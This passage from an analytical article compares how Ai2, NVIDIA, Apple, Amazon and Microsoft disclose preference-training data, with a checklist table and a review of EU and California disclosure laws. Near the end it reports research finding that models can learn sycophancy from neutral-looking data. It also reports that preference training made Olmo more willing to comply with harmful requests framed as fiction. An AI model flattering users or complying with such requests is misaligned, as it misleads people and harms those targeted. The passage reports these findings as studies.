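For most Tülu 3 prompts, Ai2 had four models respond and GPT-4o grade each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. Ai2 used the response with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Microsoft also averaged grades for part of Phi-4's data, where style and detail could outweigh accuracy. Two of Tülu 3's four grades concern truth, so a well-styled but wrong answer is less likely to be preferred.

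Ai2 created nearly 20,000 other pairs without grading. It took a prompt with several requirements, had GPT-4o relax one of them, and used a response to the relaxed prompt as the rejected response to the original. For example, if the original prompt asks for a letter of under 100 words, a 300-word letter written without that limit becomes the rejected response.

Ai2 also tested how much the choice of judge mattered. It had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The average benchmark scores ranged only from 56.6 to 57.3, with GPT-4o slightly ahead. Such similar scores don't show that the judges agreed with one another, let alone with people.

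In another experiment, Ai2 took prompts from existing preference datasets, including NVIDIA's human-labelled HelpSteer2, and generated new responses and AI labels with its own method. Models trained on the new versions scored higher, but the improvement may come from newer models having written better responses rather than from the AI labels. Having GPT-4o relabel the original responses would have been a cleaner test of whether AI labels work better than human ones.

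For *Olmo 3*, Ai2 went further and made many pairs without anyone comparing the responses. It had Qwen3 32B write the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, write the rejected one. If the small model gave the tenant better advice, Ai2 would still label the large model's response as preferred. Ai2 calls this delta learning, because the model learns from the difference (delta) between a stronger and a weaker response. This method produced all the pairs for the reasoning models and about half of those for the Instruct models.

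The method works even when training on the preferred responses alone no longer helps. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made Olmo's reasoning model worse, but training it to prefer the same kind of reasoning over much weaker attempts improved it. Ai2 found that AI-judged pairs also need a large contrast between the two responses. When it first updated its judging method with a newer judge and stronger models, the average score was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from its older data. Always including weak models and rejecting the worst response raised the score to 57.4. Delta learning alone reached 57.6, and combining the two sources reached 60.4.

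*Olmo 3* describes preference training as a way to increase capability, whereas earlier work mainly treated it as a way to match human values. Most of its preference pairs are based on the assumption that bigger models write better answers. That is often reasonable for a maths problem, but it is a weak guide to what a bereaved person would want in a condolence message.

People's tastes still influenced the result. In informal "vibe tests", Ai2's researchers almost always preferred shorter, more direct answers. Larger models and AI judges tend to favour long ones, so Ai2 removed chat pairs in which the two responses differed by more than 100 tokens, accepting lower scores on some maths tests as a result. The vibe tests helped decide which version of the model Ai2 released, but it gives no figures for them.

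### NVIDIA's human comparisons

HelpSteer3 shows how much a developer can disclose about human labels. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI managed those who labelled general, science and coding tasks, and Translated managed the multilingual work. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and coding annotators needed experience as software engineers. Wang and colleagues also list the annotators' locations. For general tasks, 57% were in the United States, while the largest groups for coding were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%).

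The annotators chose among six levels of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or marked both responses as invalid. They could not choose a tie. They also wrote a short reason for each choice, graded each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and ticked boxes for specific faults. They could search the internet but not use AI tools.

Wang and colleagues print the guidelines at length. Annotators had to base their preference mainly on overall helpfulness, then on correctness, then on clarity. Length normally counted only when everything else was equal. In one example, about the winner of the 2024 European football championship, an answer that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names the wrong team but gets both details right.

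The guidelines also required annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset would probably not include the tenant's question about the deposit. Annotators also skipped requests for unsafe content. A developer who wanted a model to handle such questions carefully would have to collect more labels.

NVIDIA's weighted kappa of 0.89 is close to perfect agreement, but it was calculated after much of the disagreement had been removed. NVIDIA kept the three most similar scores for each pair and discarded the pair if those three were far apart. For example, if five annotators gave scores of +2, +2, +1, −1 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second response, NVIDIA would keep the first three and publish an overall preference of +2. The published record would look unanimous even though two of the five annotators preferred the first response. Wang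 and colleagues describe this filtering clearly, but their description doesn't include how many scores or pairs were removed. Apple's 20–30% disagreement rate came from random samples of its preference data, so we can't use the two figures to determine whose annotators agreed more.

Annotators' written reasons can show disagreements that their scores don't. In a sample record from the dataset card for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, three annotators preferred the same piece of code, with scores of −1, −3 and −2, but disagreed about whether it was right. The first thought it needed improvement, while the second wrote that it "accurately and thoroughly followed the instruction".

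Label strengths may also depend on which company manages the annotators. Scale AI's annotators most often called one response "better", but Translated's scores clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses. Apple's soft-label loss gives every "better" label a target of 0.85, which can't be right for both vendors if one's "better" is the other's "slightly better". Apple used outside vendors for part of its data but doesn't report checking whether they applied the labels the same way.

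### The completed checklist

In this table, D means disclosed, P means partly disclosed, and a dash means absent. The table covers only each developer's own report or announcement, plus the dataset card for HelpSteer3 and the safety paper for Phi-3. It excludes leaks, service cards and answers to Stanford. Where an AI judge supplied the labels, "annotators" means the judge and "instructions" means its prompt.

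| | Apple 2024 | Apple 2025 | Apple 2026 | Nova 1 | Nova 2 | Phi-3 | Phi-4 | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of comparisons | – | – | – | – | – | – | D | D | D | D |
| 2. Source of prompts | P | P | – | P | – | P | P | D | D | D |
| 3. Models that responded | P | – | – | – | – | P | D | D | D | D |
| 4. Label scale | D | P | – | – | – | P | D | D | P | D |
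| 5. Annotators | P | – | – | – | – | P | D | D | D | D |
| 6. Instructions | – | – | – | – | – | P | D | D | P | D |
| 7. Pay and conditions | – | – | – | – | – | P | n/a | n/a | n/a | P |
| 8. Agreement | – | P | – | – | – | P | – | – | – | P |
| 9. Human and AI shares | – | P | – | – | – | – | P | D | D | D |
| 10. Release of the data | – | – | – | – | – | P | – | D | D | D |

Several marks are debatable. Apple's 2024 report gets partial credit for annotators because it mentions in-house labellers and outside vendors, though it doesn't state whether either group made the ordinary preference comparisons. It gets partial credit for prompts because it states that Apple used no personal data from users and that vendors helped with the adversarial prompts.

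Apple's 2025 report and HelpSteer3 both get a P for agreement, but for different reasons. Apple's report gives an agreement rate but not the number of graders per pair. HelpSteer3 gives the number of graders and the formula, but NVIDIA applies the formula only after filtering.

Phi-3 has eight partial marks, most of them because it cites public datasets. If only Microsoft's own statements counted, most of its column would be dashes.

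Phi-4 comes close to a D for human and AI shares because GPT-4o's grades account for about 94% of the pairs in the second round, but the origin of the remaining labels is less clear. The "n/a" for pay does not account for the human safety comparisons that Microsoft adapted. Olmo 3 gets a P for its label scale and instructions because it relies on the judging method from Tülu 3 instead of describing it again.

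Nova 1 would get another P, for annotators, if Amazon's answers to Stanford counted. HelpSteer3 gets a D for release even though its preference records omit the discarded scores and the five grades for each response.

Five of the six Ds in the company columns belong to Phi-4, where the labeller was mostly an AI judge or an answer check. The sixth is Apple's 2024 label scale, the only fact about new human labels that any of the three companies fully disclosed in these reports. AI labels are easier to document, but HelpSteer3 shows that a developer can document human labels too.

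### Two common impressions

Ai2, an open lab, uses few new human labels. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 together draw on about 814,000 preference pairs, and neither report describes any new human comparisons among them. Cost is a likely reason. HelpSteer3's 40,476 pairs needed at least 121,000 human judgments, which at Lambert's prices would cost from about $121,000 to over $1.2 million. AI labels for all 259,922 of Olmo 3's Instruct pairs would cost less than $2,600.

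NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is the obvious exception, although NVIDIA has far more money than a typical open lab. The first half of the impression is also too generous, because Ai2 doesn't report how often its judges agree with people, which is arguably the most important fact about an AI judge. Without that figure, readers can't tell how well the labels represent anyone's preferences, even though they can see every label.

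Apple's 2024 report describes its human label format more fully than some open releases do, but only in a narrow sense. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 have no human label format to describe, because Ai2 collected no human comparisons for them. The comparison is a little unfair to them, since Tülu 3 describes its AI judge's grades just as fully. HelpSteer3, the open release with new human labels, gives more detail than Apple. It defines every point on each 1-to-5 scale, whereas Apple leaves terms such as truthfulness undefined.

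One unusual strength of Apple's account is that it explains how each level of preference changes the reward model's loss, including the four target values. Even a complete dataset can lack an explanation of how to use a "slightly better" label in training.

### Explaining a method and releasing the data

Another developer could write code from the equations in Apple's 2024 report, but to repeat the training, it would have to collect its own comparisons and guess the settings. If the results were disappointing, the developer couldn't tell whether the method, the data or the guessed settings were at fault.

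Phi-4's preference data is easier to imitate because another developer could give Microsoft's instructions to GPT-4o and make similar pairs, though not identical ones. Developers can download the Tülu 3 pairs instead of recreating them, and the labels remain usable even if OpenAI retires the version of GPT-4o that produced them. Lambert and colleagues also publish the training settings and report that DPO for the 8B model took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

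Few groups could recruit 6,400 annotators to repeat HelpSteer3's data collection, but they don't have to, because the labels are available to anyone.

Released data also let outsiders check a developer's claims, including the number of preference pairs. Ai2's download page lists about 273,000 and 337,000 pairs for the two smaller Tülu 3 models, slightly more than the report gives. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a count of 259,786 pairs for Olmo 3's Instruct dataset, 136 fewer than the Olmo 3 report. These differences are trivial, but without released data, outsiders could not find even a large one in Apple's or Amazon's reports.

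The same paper looked for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In 9,895 pairs, one response agreed with an opinion or claim in the prompt and the other did not. The agreeing response was preferred in only 34% of these pairs overall, but in 87% of those where the user was right. When the claim couldn't be verified, the two responses were preferred almost equally often. On this measure, the dataset doesn't favor sycophancy. But as the paper's title suggests, a model can learn sycophancy from data that look neutral, so this result doesn't prove that the data are harmless.

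Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, found a more serious fault. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction (Ai2, 2026). Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one discouraged the request. It then tested changes to the data that might fix the problem without losing the gains elsewhere.

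*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), apparently the paper behind that account, also found preference pairs that taught the model details of a benchmark, which makes its score on that benchmark unreliable. It also identified a cluster of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Preference training made Olmo more willing to write these stories, a change that a safety team would be unlikely to test for.

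Ai2's own results had hinted at the safety problem. The safety score for its 32-billion-parameter Instruct model fell from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO, although the score for the 7-billion-parameter model barely changed. If a company had reported the same two numbers without releasing the preference pairs, outsiders could only have speculated about the cause.

Openness didn't prevent the fault. Ai2 released the pairs with the problem in them, and outsiders didn't report it until months later. Apple, Amazon and Microsoft may well check their own data more carefully before training, but when they miss a problem, only they can trace it.

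### Reasons for withholding details

The three companies rarely explain why they leave preference data out. OpenAI, by contrast, cited competition and safety in its 2023 GPT-4 report as reasons for withholding training details.

Companies have some competitive reason to withhold the comparisons themselves, which can cost millions of dollars and which a rival could use immediately. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that no developer of a top-50 model on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, had released the model's post-training data. Ai2 is a non-profit, and NVIDIA sells the chips that other developers train on, so neither loses as much by giving data away. Companies have much less competitive reason to withhold the number of comparisons, the agreement rate or the annotators' pay. Meta published the number of comparisons for *Llama 2*, and it's hard to see what a rival could have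 gained from it.

Vendors' contracts often forbid release, but a company can negotiate them. NVIDIA's vendors obtained annotators' consent for their data to be used in model training. NVIDIA also made an agreement with the French company Mistral that let it release responses from two of Mistral's models. It used no ChatGPT responses, even in the earlier turns of conversations. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's terms can limit the commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4, a problem that may also affect Ai2's pairs. A company can't easily undo a restrictive contract it has already signed, but it could ask for different terms next time.

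Privacy is a good reason not to publish prompts from customers. NVIDIA avoided the problem in HelpSteer3 by using conversations that were already public and having annotators flag personal information. Public conversations may differ from what a company's own users ask, so Microsoft AI's Copilot prompts are probably more useful for training Copilot than anything in HelpSteer3. But privacy doesn't explain why a company would withhold the label scale or the annotators' instructions.

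Safety is a reason both to withhold preference data and to release it. Adversarial prompts and detailed harmful responses could help someone misuse a model, and publishing the guidelines might reveal its limits. NVIDIA avoided this risk by excluding unsafe material from HelpSteer3, so that dataset does not show how to release safety labels. Anthropic and *BeaverTails* did release safety labels, and Microsoft then used them to make Phi-3 safer. Released data also helped researchers improve safety in the Goodfire study. A company that still considers the examples too risky could let a few outside researchers inspect them privately.

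### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. Providers have until August 2027 to do this for models that were on the EU market before August 2025, such as Phi-3, Phi-4 and the first Nova models.

Amazon has published a summary for Nova 2 Lite on the model's AWS service card. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin assessed it on 4 August 2026, a week after Amazon had last updated it. AIAL gave it a C+ for transparency (72%) and a C+ for usefulness (62%). The summary mostly followed the template, but it didn't list the large public datasets Amazon had used, and its descriptions were too general. (An undated AIAL entry for Amazon Nova 2 reports that no summary could be found, but it links to the same model and is probably out of date.)

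AIAL's assessment doesn't mention human preference data. It grades sections on public, private, scraped, user and synthetic data and on data processing, none of them specifically about human labels. The section on user data, which should disclose whether conversations from Amazon's public Nova site became training prompts, had the lowest transparency score, at 45%. The rest of the service card mentions RLHF only briefly.

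California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they used, including those for fine-tuning. The summary must give the number of data points, which can be a broad range, and the types of labels in any labelled data. It must also say whether the datasets include personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data. A specific summary from Apple or Amazon could fill in part of the checklist, especially the number of comparisons and the label scale.

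AWS's general disclosure about generative AI development looks like Amazon's response to this law. It mentions preference ranking only as a possibility and gives no details for any Nova model. Neither Apple nor Microsoft is confirmed to have published an EU summary or a California disclosure for the models in the table.

Neither law requires companies to disclose the instructions given to annotators, their pay or how often they agreed with each other, so a company could comply with both and still have dashes in those three rows.
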